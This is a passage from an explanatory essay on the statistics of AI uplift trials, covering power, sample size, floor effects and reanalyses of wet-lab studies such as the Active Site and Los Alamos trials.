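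Refusals also weaken the treatment. Suppose 90% of the AI arm open the chatbot, but a third of them are refused help at the decisive step and give up. Only 60% of the arm get help, so a 10-point effect shrinks to 6 points, while the usage log still shows 90%. The 6-point estimate measures the effect of the safeguarded product and understates what the model can do. Giving people several models makes refusals matter less, because they can ask another model. In the novice study, which gave people several models, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of trouble with safeguards. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because some of these participants may never have triggered a safeguard.

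The model can also change during the trial. If the provider updates it halfway through, and the old version added 5 points and the new one 15, the trial will show an effect of about 10 points, which is wrong for both versions. This is still a fair estimate of the effect of access to a changing product over those months, provided that the change came at the same stage of every participant's work. If half the participants had already finished, the two halves received different treatments. Some researchers change the model on purpose. The novice study added Claude Opus 4 midway, to match what people outside the study could use, and found that the addition had no significant effect on its results, though only 11% of participants used the new model.

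Researchers can avoid the problem by using the same model version throughout the trial, but they need the provider to promise not to change the model or the filters around it. A fixed model also goes out of date, so the longer the trial runs, the less its result applies to the models people are using when it is published.

If participants lack skill with AI, the usual remedy is to train them, and this should happen before randomisation. Anyone who dislikes the course then leaves before being assigned to an arm, and nobody pays less attention because they already know they won't get the chatbot. The drawback is that the control arm learns to use the tool it must avoid. Researchers can also measure skill with AI beforehand and randomise stronger and weaker users separately, so that neither arm gets most of the skilled users.

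### Why researchers cannot hide the treatment

Chatbots have no equivalent of the placebo pill that the control arm takes in a drug trial. A fake chatbot that gave useless answers would fool people for a few minutes, then waste their time and make the real one look better than it is. Kelly and colleagues suggest giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features switched off. This prevents the benefits of a better layout from being credited to the model, but people can still tell that they have no AI.

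Participants may behave differently because they know which group they are in. People with AI may grow confident and persist, or relax and stop checking. People without it may feel disadvantaged and give up early, or work harder to prove they can manage. Some of METR's programmers said that being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was productive, although the slowdown did not clearly depend on how they described their use. The programmers had also wrongly forecast that AI would speed them up, which shows that a strong belief in AI does not always produce a better result.

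Whether these reactions count as bias depends on the arm. An attacker with a chatbot knows that he has one, so any extra confidence is part of the real effect of access. But control participants are disappointed because they were assigned to go without a chatbot, which doesn't happen to attackers outside the trial. This disappointment lowers the control arm's success rate and inflates the uplift. Researchers can look for it by recording how long people in each arm actively work, but they can't fully separate giving up from being stuck. A trial that compares two models is less exposed to this problem because it can put both behind the same chat window without telling participants which one they have.

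### Access as people use it now, or skilled use?

A trial can aim to estimate the effect of offering people access to AI, given how they use it today, or the effect the model would have for people who use it well. The intention-to-treat result for untrained participants estimates the first effect, which reflects their clumsy prompts and abandoned conversations. Dividing that result by the 70% corrects for people who did not use AI as assigned, but it does not give the second effect, because those who did use AI still had only the skill they came with.

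One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people often conflate the effect of AI access as people use it now with its effect under skilled use, and that safety decisions usually depend on what will happen over the next few years as users improve. That seems right. A decision to release a model or relax its safeguards requires an estimate of the effect under skilled use, because the model may be available long after today's beginners have learned to use it. The people of most concern may also try harder to use it well than a paid volunteer would. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once users have become skilled. The effect under current use better predicts misuse over the next few months, and a developer that can still tighten its safeguards may give it more weight.

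Suppose 20% of novices succeed with the web alone, 26% with the web and a new model, and 34% with both after a good course in using AI. If the smallest effect of concern is 10 percentage points, the model's effect is below that threshold for untrained people (6 points) and above it for trained people (14 points). To measure both effects, researchers would have to assign the course at random and include some of the web-only group, in case the course alone improves results.

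It is still unclear how much training is enough. The Active Site participants had four hours, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during their programmers' first 50 hours with the main AI tool. At first, only one programmer was recorded as having more than 50 hours, and that programmer seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second programmer then told them that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. When his tasks were included, the speedup fell to roughly zero.

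## How many participants does an uplift trial need?

The invented trial, with 50 people per arm, would fail to detect a real rise in success from 20% to 30% about four times in five. The required sample size depends on the base rate, the effect the researchers want to detect, and the rates of false positives and false negatives they will tolerate. They have to settle these before anyone attempts the task. If they guess the base rate badly, the trial can be several times too small.

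### From the standard error to the sample size

Call the success rates p₁ in the control arm and p₂ in the AI arm. With n people per arm, the standard error of the difference is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

With success rates of 20% and 30% and 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 8.6 percentage points. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points. The true effect is 10 points, so the trial reaches significance only if the observed difference is, by chance, at least about 7 points larger than the true one.

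A larger n shrinks the standard error and lowers that bar. The observed difference varies around the true one, and in 80% of trials it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. A trial therefore has 80% power when the true difference equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n per arm = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In the example that is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 people per arm. The researchers needed 580 participants and had 100.

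The 2.8 changes with the error rates. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the trial needs about a third more people. A one-sided test replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and needs about a fifth fewer people, but it cannot show that AI made people perform worse. A two-sided test with 80% power and a threshold of p < 0.005 would need about 490 people per arm.

Sample size depends most on the effect size, because the formula divides by its square. Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of participants needed. Researchers often enter the effect they expect to find. For a safety decision, they should enter the smallest effect that would change the decision, because a trial planned around a larger effect will often miss it.

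### The plan behind the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial around success rates of 18.8% with the web and 40.4% with AI. They derived the web figure from simulated control-arm success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three core tasks. The product of these rates is 13%. They also assumed that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another, which raised the figure to 18.8%.

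They chose a one-sided test at 5% and 90% power, so the multiplier is (1.64 + 1.28)², or about 8.56. The formula above then gives 72 people per arm. A slightly more exact version, which computes the significance threshold as if both arms had the same success rate, gives 75. They aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts and enrolled 153, of whom 25 left early or missed too many sessions.

The calculation was sound, but only 6.6% of the control arm completed the three tasks. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions but the same test and power.

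| Assumed success rates | Where they come from | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% | The trial's plan | 75 |
| 12% and 27% | A survey of experts and experienced forecasters | about 120 |
| 18.8% and 28.8% | The planned base rate and a 10-point effect | about 310 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | The observed base rate, doubled | about 350 |

The last row requires a large sample because doubling a 6.6% base rate adds only 6.6 points, compared with the 21.6 points in the plan. Sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so the smaller difference multiplies the sample by nearly eleven. Success rates near zero also vary less by chance, which alone would cut the sample by more than half, but that offsets only part of the increase. At Active Site's average cost per participant, a trial with 700 people would cost almost $9 million.

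The forecasts in the second row were lower than the plan's figures but still too high. Under those forecasts, 75 people per arm would have given about 75% power instead of 90%.

### When the outcome is a score

Many trials grade participants on a scale. The unit of measurement is then the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. Turning the earlier formula round gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size would detect with the chosen power:

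minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ n)

With 25 people per arm, √(2 ÷ 25) is 0.28, so the minimum detectable effect is about 0.8 standard deviations. An effect this large would lift the average person in the AI arm above 79% of the control arm, if scores follow a bell curve.

| People per arm | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations | Share of the control arm that the average person with AI would outscore |
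|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 90% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 79% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 58% |

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a trial of 52 developers, close in size to the second row, which found that AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test. A trial of that size has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of half a standard deviation, so if it had found no effect, a substantial loss of skill would still have been quite possible.

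When the arms differ in size, √(1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂) replaces √(2 ÷ n), and the size of the smaller arm matters most. The trial of Claude Mythos Preview compared 12 biologists who used the model with 6 who used the web, so its minimum detectable effect was at least 1.4 standard deviations.

A trial needs fewer participants if it analyses scores instead of recording only whether each person passes. If half of the participants pass, a pass-or-fail trial needs about 1.6 times as many people to detect a small effect. The smaller sample is worthwhile only if extra points bring someone closer to completing the real task.

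### Five people per arm

The formulas rely on approximations that fail in very small trials, but these trials have few enough possible outcomes to count. Suppose a trial has five people per arm and four people succeed, all of them in the AI arm. There are 210 ways to pick four people out of ten, and in 5 of these all four belong to the AI arm. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce this result 5 times in 210, or 2.4% of the time. With three successes, all in the AI arm, the figure is 10 in 120, or 8.3%. With five people per arm, a one-sided Fisher's exact test reaches the 5% level only if the AI arm has at least four more successes than the control arm.

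Few real effects are that large. If AI tripled the success rate from 20% to 60%, the trial would produce a significant result only about one time in seven. Even if everyone in the AI group succeeded, the result would be significant only 74% of the time at that base rate, because two or more of the five control participants would often succeed too.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the Los Alamos pilot, which had ten employees with no laboratory experience, five in each arm. They had about three days for a harmless task and could try it twice.

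| Outcome | Web only | Web and AI | One-sided p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

(The researchers write that one more control participant succeeded at the second attempt, but their table of individual results shows two, which matches their total of three.)

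The first row shows a difference of 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −16 to +73. In the other rows the difference is 20 points, which is one person. The last row shows the outcome the researchers defined as success. The second attempts are also harder to interpret, because people who had got stuck received advice from an expert before trying again. The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but they are also consistent with no uplift.

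The paper acknowledges that the pilot lacked power, but argues that uplift studies shouldn't seek it because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. It recommends that researchers instead record in detail how AI changes the way people work. Those records are valuable, but the argument against power doesn't follow, because differences between people are the reason for random assignment and a large sample. Without both, a researcher who sees three people succeed with AI and one succeed without it can't tell whether the AI helped or the more able people happened to get it.

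The Los Alamos researchers also suggest a rule of thumb for sample size: divide 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up on AI after a recent failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the AI arm needs at least 100 participants. The researchers say this is enough to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time, but 100 participants have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. The rule also leaves out the control arm, so it addresses whether anyone can succeed with AI, not whether AI made the difference.

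The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run laboratory studies, but has published much less about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no number of participants, control-arm success rate or confidence interval for this finding, though AISI says it aims to publish more. Uplift is the difference between success with AI and success without it, so the novices' success doesn't by itself show uplift. The link with heavier use is also weak evidence of uplift, because more motivated participants may both send more messages and do better work, and people who give up early stop sending messages. Hong and colleagues found no such link for cell culture.

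AISI's odds ratio for written protocols, 4.7, is much more informative because it comes with an interval, 2.8 to 7.9. An interval that narrow would require at least 130 people per arm if each person wrote one protocol.

### Why significant results from small trials are too large

In a small trial, only a large estimate can be statistically significant. In the invented trial, the true effect is 10 points, but an observed difference must be at least about 17 points to be significant. Every significant result therefore overstates the benefit, and their average is about 22 points, more than twice the true effect.

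The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a type M error, for magnitude. They call a significant estimate with the wrong sign a type S error, which would make a helpful model appear to harm performance or the reverse. The table shows how often each error would occur if AI raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations and researchers used a two-sided 5% test.

| People per arm | Chance of a significant result | Average overstatement when significant | Significant results with the wrong sign |
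|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 5.3 times | 11% |
| 25 | 11% | 3.4 times | 4% |
| 100 | 29% | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 400 | 81% | 1.1 times | almost none |

This exaggeration appears when people pay attention only to the significant results, because those come from the trials in which chance favored the AI. Small samples alone do not cause it. If researchers ran the invented trial many times and averaged all the estimates, they would get 10 points. A developer can remove most of the problem by reporting every trial it runs, with its estimate and interval, although readers may still mistake the most striking result for a typical one.

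The error can also make the next trial too small. Suppose a team treats 22 points as the true effect and plans a follow-up with 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to 42%. The formula gives about 65 people per arm. If the true effect is 10 points, the follow-up has about a 27% chance of reaching significance, and if it doesn't, people may conclude that the first result was a fluke or that the newer model helps less.

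### What a pilot is good for

A pilot can show whether a trial works, and five people are enough to discover a problem that affects nearly everyone. The Los Alamos researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech. Volunteers found it distracting, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing red buttons on equipment that had none, so the researchers switched to a text-based model. They also learned that their task was too easy to separate the arms well, since most people without AI could do most of it.

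METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a new design in which participants worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random, and had eight hours to make the same model-training code run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone worked on one assigned task and nobody had to give up AI, the design avoids two of the problems that spoiled METR's second trial with programmers.

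Pilots are much less useful for estimating the numbers that go into the sample-size formula. If one of five control participants succeeds, the result is compatible with a base rate from 4% to 62%. Measuring a base rate of about 10% to within 5 points either way takes around 140 people, almost as many as the whole Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues had both pilot tests and expert advice, and suggest that future trials may need larger pilots to estimate base rates realistically. If a larger pilot is too expensive, planners can calculate the sample size for several plausible base rates and check whether the trial would still be useful at the lowest one.

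### The sizes of real trials

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. The median was 110, or 55 people per arm. If 20% of the control group succeeds, a trial of that size has 80% power only if AI raises success to about 45%. If the outcome is a score, the smallest effect the trial can detect with the same power is a little over half a standard deviation.

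Dividing the participants by skill reduces statistical power further. Aguirre and colleagues' hacking trial had 157 participants, and most of its estimates were not significant, including the 18-point uplift for novices on the easiest task. If half of the participants were novices and a fifth of those without AI succeeded, a true effect of 18 points would have reached significance less than half the time.

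Some trials of AI have been large. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 673 IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools were given work tasks, and found gains of 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of trials with 1,222 people, in which about ten minutes with AI affected how people later worked without it. Adding another hundred people costs little when the tasks are short and done on a computer, but a laboratory trial needs a bench, materials and supervision for each participant, often for weeks.

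Suitable participants are also scarce. Nobody can recruit actual attackers, and the specialists who might stand in for them are expensive. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Better pay can help, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think the pay cut in METR's second trial changed who took part. Researchers also need a new group of participants to test each new model, whereas they can simply rerun a benchmark.

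### Getting more from the same number of people

Part of the spread in results comes from differences between participants that existed before the trial. If researchers test everyone's ability beforehand, they can subtract the part of each final score that the earlier test predicts, a method called covariate adjustment. When the two scores correlate at r, this reduces both the variance and the necessary sample by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.7 cuts the sample by about half, so 25 people per arm would give about the same statistical power as 49 without adjustment. The reduction is usually smaller for pass-or-fail outcomes.

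Few trials will find such a good predictor. In the Active Site trial's control arm, people with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but prior biology experience might matter more in other trials. Researchers should measure the predictor before random assignment, so that access to AI cannot influence it. They should also name it in the registered plan.

Blocking uses the same information earlier, by randomising stronger and weaker participants separately. This helps most when the trial is tiny. Suppose four of the ten people in a pilot would succeed with or without AI. Randomisation without blocking would put at least three of them in the AI arm 26% of the time, which would reproduce the first-attempt result at Los Alamos even if the model were useless. Blocking on a good aptitude test makes that split less likely. The Active Site trial blocked participants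 by whether they preferred morning or afternoon sessions, to make sure there was enough bench space. This probably did little for its power.

In a sequential trial, the researchers analyse the results partway through and may stop early. They must use a stricter test, because testing the data five times at the usual 5% cut-off raises the false-positive rate to about 14%. One common rule requires p below about 0.005 at the halfway point and below 0.048 at the end, and adds only about 1% to the maximum sample. A trial with 80% power will stop at halfway about one time in five if the effect is the size the researchers planned for, and nearly nine times in ten if it is twice that size. Trials that stop early tend to overstate the effect, for the same reason that small significant trials do.

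This works only if people take part in batches. Active Site randomised all 153 participants at once, so by the time anyone had finished, it was too late to use fewer people. With batches, the researchers could also have checked the overall success rate in the first batch, without looking at who had AI, and seen that the tasks were much harder than they had assumed. They could then have recruited more people or given participants more time. The drawback of batches is that later ones may have to use a different model from the first.

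Pooling combines data from trials that are too small on their own. If five teams each ran the invented trial with the same task, model and control, there would be about a 30% chance that none of them got a significant result, and a reader who counted the results might decide that the model is harmless. The pooled data would have 250 people per arm and about 74% power. For now, trials differ so much in their tasks, models and controls that an average would be hard to interpret. If the true uplift is 5 points in some trials and 15 in others, a pooled estimate of 10 describes none of them. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees propose shared task libraries, which would help because several organisations could then add participants to what is in effect one trial. The Los Alamos researchers similarly favour a consortium that would run one or a few large experiments to find out where AI helps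 people, then use the findings to build benchmarks for testing later models cheaply.

Pooling also requires access to trials without significant results. Of the 16 studies in the interviews, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. If teams released only significant results, pooling fifty copies of the invented trial would produce a very precise estimate of 22 points when the true effect was 10.

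## What can a trial show when almost everyone fails the task?

A trial with many participants can still show little if the task is too hard for them. When nearly everyone in both arms fails, most of the people AI helped fail too, so the help doesn't show up in the results. Researchers call this loss of information a floor effect. When the same thing happens because nearly everyone succeeds, it is called a ceiling effect.

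Suppose skill at a task follows a bell curve, AI raises everyone's skill by 0.4 standard deviations, and the trial records only who passes. People far below the pass mark would improve but still fail. The table shows how many participants a two-sided test at the 5% level would need for different pass marks.

| Control arm's success rate | AI arm's success rate | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
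| 1% | 2.7% | about 980 |
| 6.6% | 13.4% | about 300 |
| 20% | 33% | about 180 |
| 50% | 66% | about 155 |
| 95% | 98% | about 605 |

AI helps by the same amount in every row. If the researchers could measure skill directly instead of recording passes, about 100 people per arm would be enough, whatever the pass mark.

### The Active Site trial

The second row uses the control arm's success rate in the Active Site trial, which Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, gave no technical help, and let them try as often as they liked. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant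 ones.

The trial had five tasks. Pipetting was a warm-up, and measuring a quantity of RNA came late in the schedule. The three core tasks, which made up the primary outcome, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The 77 people in the AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. The 76 people in the control arm had web access with AI services blocked. Both arms could read online forums but could not post on them or ask for help by email or messaging. Blinded staff assessed the samples.

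| Outcome | Web only | Web and AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
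| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

The primary outcome depends on the nine people who finished the task, four in the AI arm and five in the control arm. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, AI would have appeared to help. For a significant result, the AI arm would have needed 13 successes, about two and a half times the control arm's rate. The interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

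Someone who passed all three tasks had shown three skills, but had not carried out the whole process from start to finish. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying the product of one into the next.

The control arm showed little sign of giving up out of disappointment. Participants in the two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout. Between the second week and the last, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

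### Why so few people finished

The planned success rate of 18.8% for the control arm was based on separate estimates for the three core tasks. The plan assumed that 53% would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. The paper describes cell-culture success as much higher than anticipated, which is inconsistent with that plan. The other two estimates were far too high. The plan assumed that 58.5% of the control arm would succeed at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%.

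Expert advice and pilot tests had both made the work look easier for novices than it was. Experts seem to be poor at predicting what beginners can do. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey in which the median virologist expected 30% of the control arm to finish.

The same few people tended to succeed at every task. In the control arm, at least five people managed both DNA assembly and virus production, whereas only one or two would have if success at the two tasks had been unrelated. The primary outcome was therefore largely a count of unusually able participants, and random assignment could easily have put two more of them in one arm than the other.

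### The result for cell culture

Cell culture was the only core task with success rates well above zero. On DNA assembly, virus production and RNA measurement, between 7% and 18% of each arm succeeded. Active Site writes that success rates for individual tasks were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect, but of these four tasks that is true only of cell culture.

The AI arm's lead in cell culture was 13.6 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to +28. The p value of 0.059 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Only the 17-point lead among the 128 people who attended nearly every session was significant (p = 0.025). This may look like the real result because people who hardly came had little chance to benefit.

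In the full trial, 53 people in the AI arm succeeded and 42 in the control arm, a difference of 11. The difference was also 11 among the regular attenders, with 51 successes in the AI arm and 40 in the control arm. The attendance rule removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, most of whom had failed, so the second analysis had the same 11 extra successes in smaller groups.

Access to a chatbot could also have affected who stayed in the trial. Perhaps some people in the AI arm followed bad advice, made no progress and left, while similar people in the control arm kept trying and failed. If three more people in the AI arm had stayed and still failed, the p value would have been about 0.07. The rule also counted anyone who finished all five tasks early as having completed the trial, so inclusion depended partly on success.

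There is no sign that this happened, and the two arms lost almost equal numbers of participants. But Kelly and colleagues list over-interpreting fragile or marginal results among the threats to AI trials, and a p value that crosses 0.05 when three people stop attending is fragile. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks. The cell-culture result is best read as moderate evidence of a modest benefit.

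### Calculating power after the trial

After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its power using the control arm's actual success rate. For an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%, the power was 36%. For an odds ratio of 3, which would have raised it to about 17%, the power was 73%. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds and could well have missed a tripling. Those figures may be a little high, because the trial used Fisher's exact test, which is strict. With that test, I would expect power of roughly 25% and 60%.

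Statisticians often warn against a different calculation, in which researchers work out a trial's power afterwards from the effect it observed. This only restates the p value. A two-sided result with a p value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, and any non-significant result has less. Every trial without a significant result will therefore appear to have had low power, even a trial of 10,000 people that found a difference very close to zero. In the Active Site trial the AI arm did slightly worse, so the calculation would give a power of about 2%, which doesn't show whether the trial could have detected a real benefit.

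Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by taking only the control arm's success rate from the data and choosing the odds ratios of 2 and 3 without reference to the difference between the arms. Their figures are still approximate because only five people in the control arm succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 15%.

### Looking for progress short of success

Someone who fails at the last step of a task and someone who never starts it both count as failures in the primary outcome. The researchers tried several ways to distinguish between them, some planned before the trial and others added after seeing how few people succeeded.

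The study plan set a milestone for each task, a partial goal such as keeping cells alive through one round of growth instead of three. More people in the AI arm reached it in cell culture (75% against 64%), DNA assembly (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%), while in virus production 13% of each arm did. None of these differences was significant. Most of the milestones came late in the task, so few people reached them either, except in cell culture. In virus production, 14 people in the AI arm met the final criterion and only 10 met the milestone, so the milestone cannot have been an easier step towards it. The two criteria measured different things, and the researchers had lowered the final pass mark after the study ended.

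A finer analysis, which was not among the paper's listed planned outcomes, divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed 21 of them, and the exception was the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps depend on one another. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so if one arm happens to have a few more people who are keen to start a task, that arm may lead at every step that follows.

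Hong and colleagues therefore also analysed the furthest step each person reached, which gives one result per person and task. They used an ordinal model, which takes account of the order of the steps but doesn't require the gaps between them to be equal. It estimates one odds ratio for each task, assuming that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same amount. The probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. With the weak priors they used, this is roughly comparable to one-sided p values between 0.19 and 0.04. The assumption of an equal effect at every step fits DNA assembly badly, because the AI arm led at every step except the last, where it fell behind. A single odds ratio averages over that change.

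Results for individual steps also depend on accurate records. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI arm's notebooks for DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were correct. Only 33 used the right pieces of DNA in their final attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, of whom 12 (41%) did. The original count gave a success rate of 12 in 56 (21%), which made it look as though a lack of hands-on skill had stopped the other 44. These counts cover only the AI arm, so they do not show how the comparison with the control arm would change.

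Another planned analysis, an exploratory one, compared the average number of days participants spent before succeeding, counting those who never succeeded as taking the full 53 days. In cell culture, the average was 33 days with AI and 39 without, a difference of 6 days with an interval from 1 to 11. AI users also needed fewer attempts, a median of three against four. The evidence that AI users were faster is weaker than it looks, because participants worked on several tasks at once and those in one arm may have put cell culture first more often. For the primary outcome, the averages were 52.0 and 51.9 days. Measuring time did not avoid the floor effect there, because nearly everyone used the full 53 days.

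### Combining the five tasks

Hong and colleagues' most ambitious analysis combined all 765 results, one for each person on each task, in a Bayesian model. They did this after the trial because too few people had succeeded for the planned tests to be informative. The model accounted for differences in skill between people. It was also hierarchical, meaning it treated the effects of AI on the different tasks as related.

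Treating the effects as related leads to partial pooling, which moves each task's estimate towards the average, and moves it furthest where the task's own data are weakest. This is a compromise between estimating each task separately, which would base the RNA measurement estimate on 13 successes, and pooling the tasks completely, which would assume that AI helped equally with all of them.

For a new task of the same general kind, the statistical model estimated that AI multiplies success by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence it estimated 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate was above 1 because only nine people had finished the sequence and the data on the other tasks favored AI.

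Whether partial pooling is reasonable depends on how similar the tasks are. It assumes that, before seeing the results, the researchers had no particular reason to expect AI to help more with one task than another. They had some reason to expect less help with DNA assembly, because it required the models to analyse long sequences, which they often got wrong. Evidence that a chatbot helps people to grow cells may be a poor guide to whether it helps them to assemble DNA. Five tasks are also too few to estimate how much the effects vary, so the answer depends partly on the prior. The hierarchical model predicted held-out results only slightly better than one that estimated the five effects separately (a score of −309.0 against −310.8), so the data give little support to the pooling.

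People have already confused these estimates with one another. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but that figure is for success at a whole task, and the steps were modelled separately. Active Site's summary gives the modelled range for the core sequence, 0.69 to 2.4. The nine successes alone give a much wider range, 0.24 to 2.62. The upper limit for one typical task is also 2.62, but this is a coincidence. The two limits are not interchangeable, because small gains at each of several tasks can multiply into a larger gain over the whole sequence.

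I would give the pooled estimate some weight as a summary of the five tasks. It is much weaker evidence about the core sequence, where it relies on an assumption the researchers adopted after seeing the results.

### Does it matter if people get further but still fail?

Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress would be meaningful even without final success, because people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. Whether they are depends on what stops people from finishing. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people reach the last step without AI and 60 reach it with AI. If one in ten of those who reach the last step complete it, AI raises the number who finish from 4 to 6, an increase that a trial of this size would usually miss. If the last step requires a skill that nobody can learn in eight weeks, nobody finishes in either group.

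The extra 20 people may also be less able than the 40 who would have got there without help. In DNA assembly, 22 people in the AI arm reached the milestone and 12 of them finished, while 18 in the control arm reached it and 14 finished. This would fit AI helping weaker participants reach the milestone but not finish. It could also be chance, and random assignment doesn't protect this comparison from bias, because it includes only people who reached the milestone.

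The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues supports the argument for taking partial progress seriously. Choosing the right pieces of DNA is done on a computer, and they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. If all 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose wrongly may also have been clumsier at the bench. But it suggests that a better model could help some of the people who made partial progress to finish.

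The trial also stopped after eight weeks, whereas an attacker could continue for longer. Researchers could test whether early progress leads to success by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants another month. Without such a test, the step-by-step results are good reason to expect that AI helps novices get started, and to repeat the trial with newer models. They are not evidence that mid-2025 models enabled more novices to complete the whole sequence.

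### Designing a trial that avoids the floor

A pilot can detect a floor without an AI arm, since it only needs to check how many people succeed with the web alone. Suppose researchers run 20 people through the tasks and treat one success or none as a warning. If the true success rate is the 18.8% Active Site had planned for, they would get a false alarm about 9% of the time. If it is 6.6%, they would get the warning about 62% of the time. The pilot could therefore miss a floor, but it could also keep a trial costing millions from being wasted. Its main drawback is that it has to last as long as the trial.

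The Active Site trial now serves as a pilot for later trials. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes for METR that it established a baseline for novice ability, which had been a major point of disagreement. He gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. If 6.6% of control participants again succeeded, a trial of the same size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point uplift.

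Graded outcomes provide more information from the same participants if researchers define the grades before the trial. Researchers also need to check that each grade is harder to reach than the one below it, and to base each grade on something they can verify. In the Active Site analysis, the lowest grade above zero relied on participants' own reports that they had started. The trouble with the DNA requests shows that a plausible record can also mislead.

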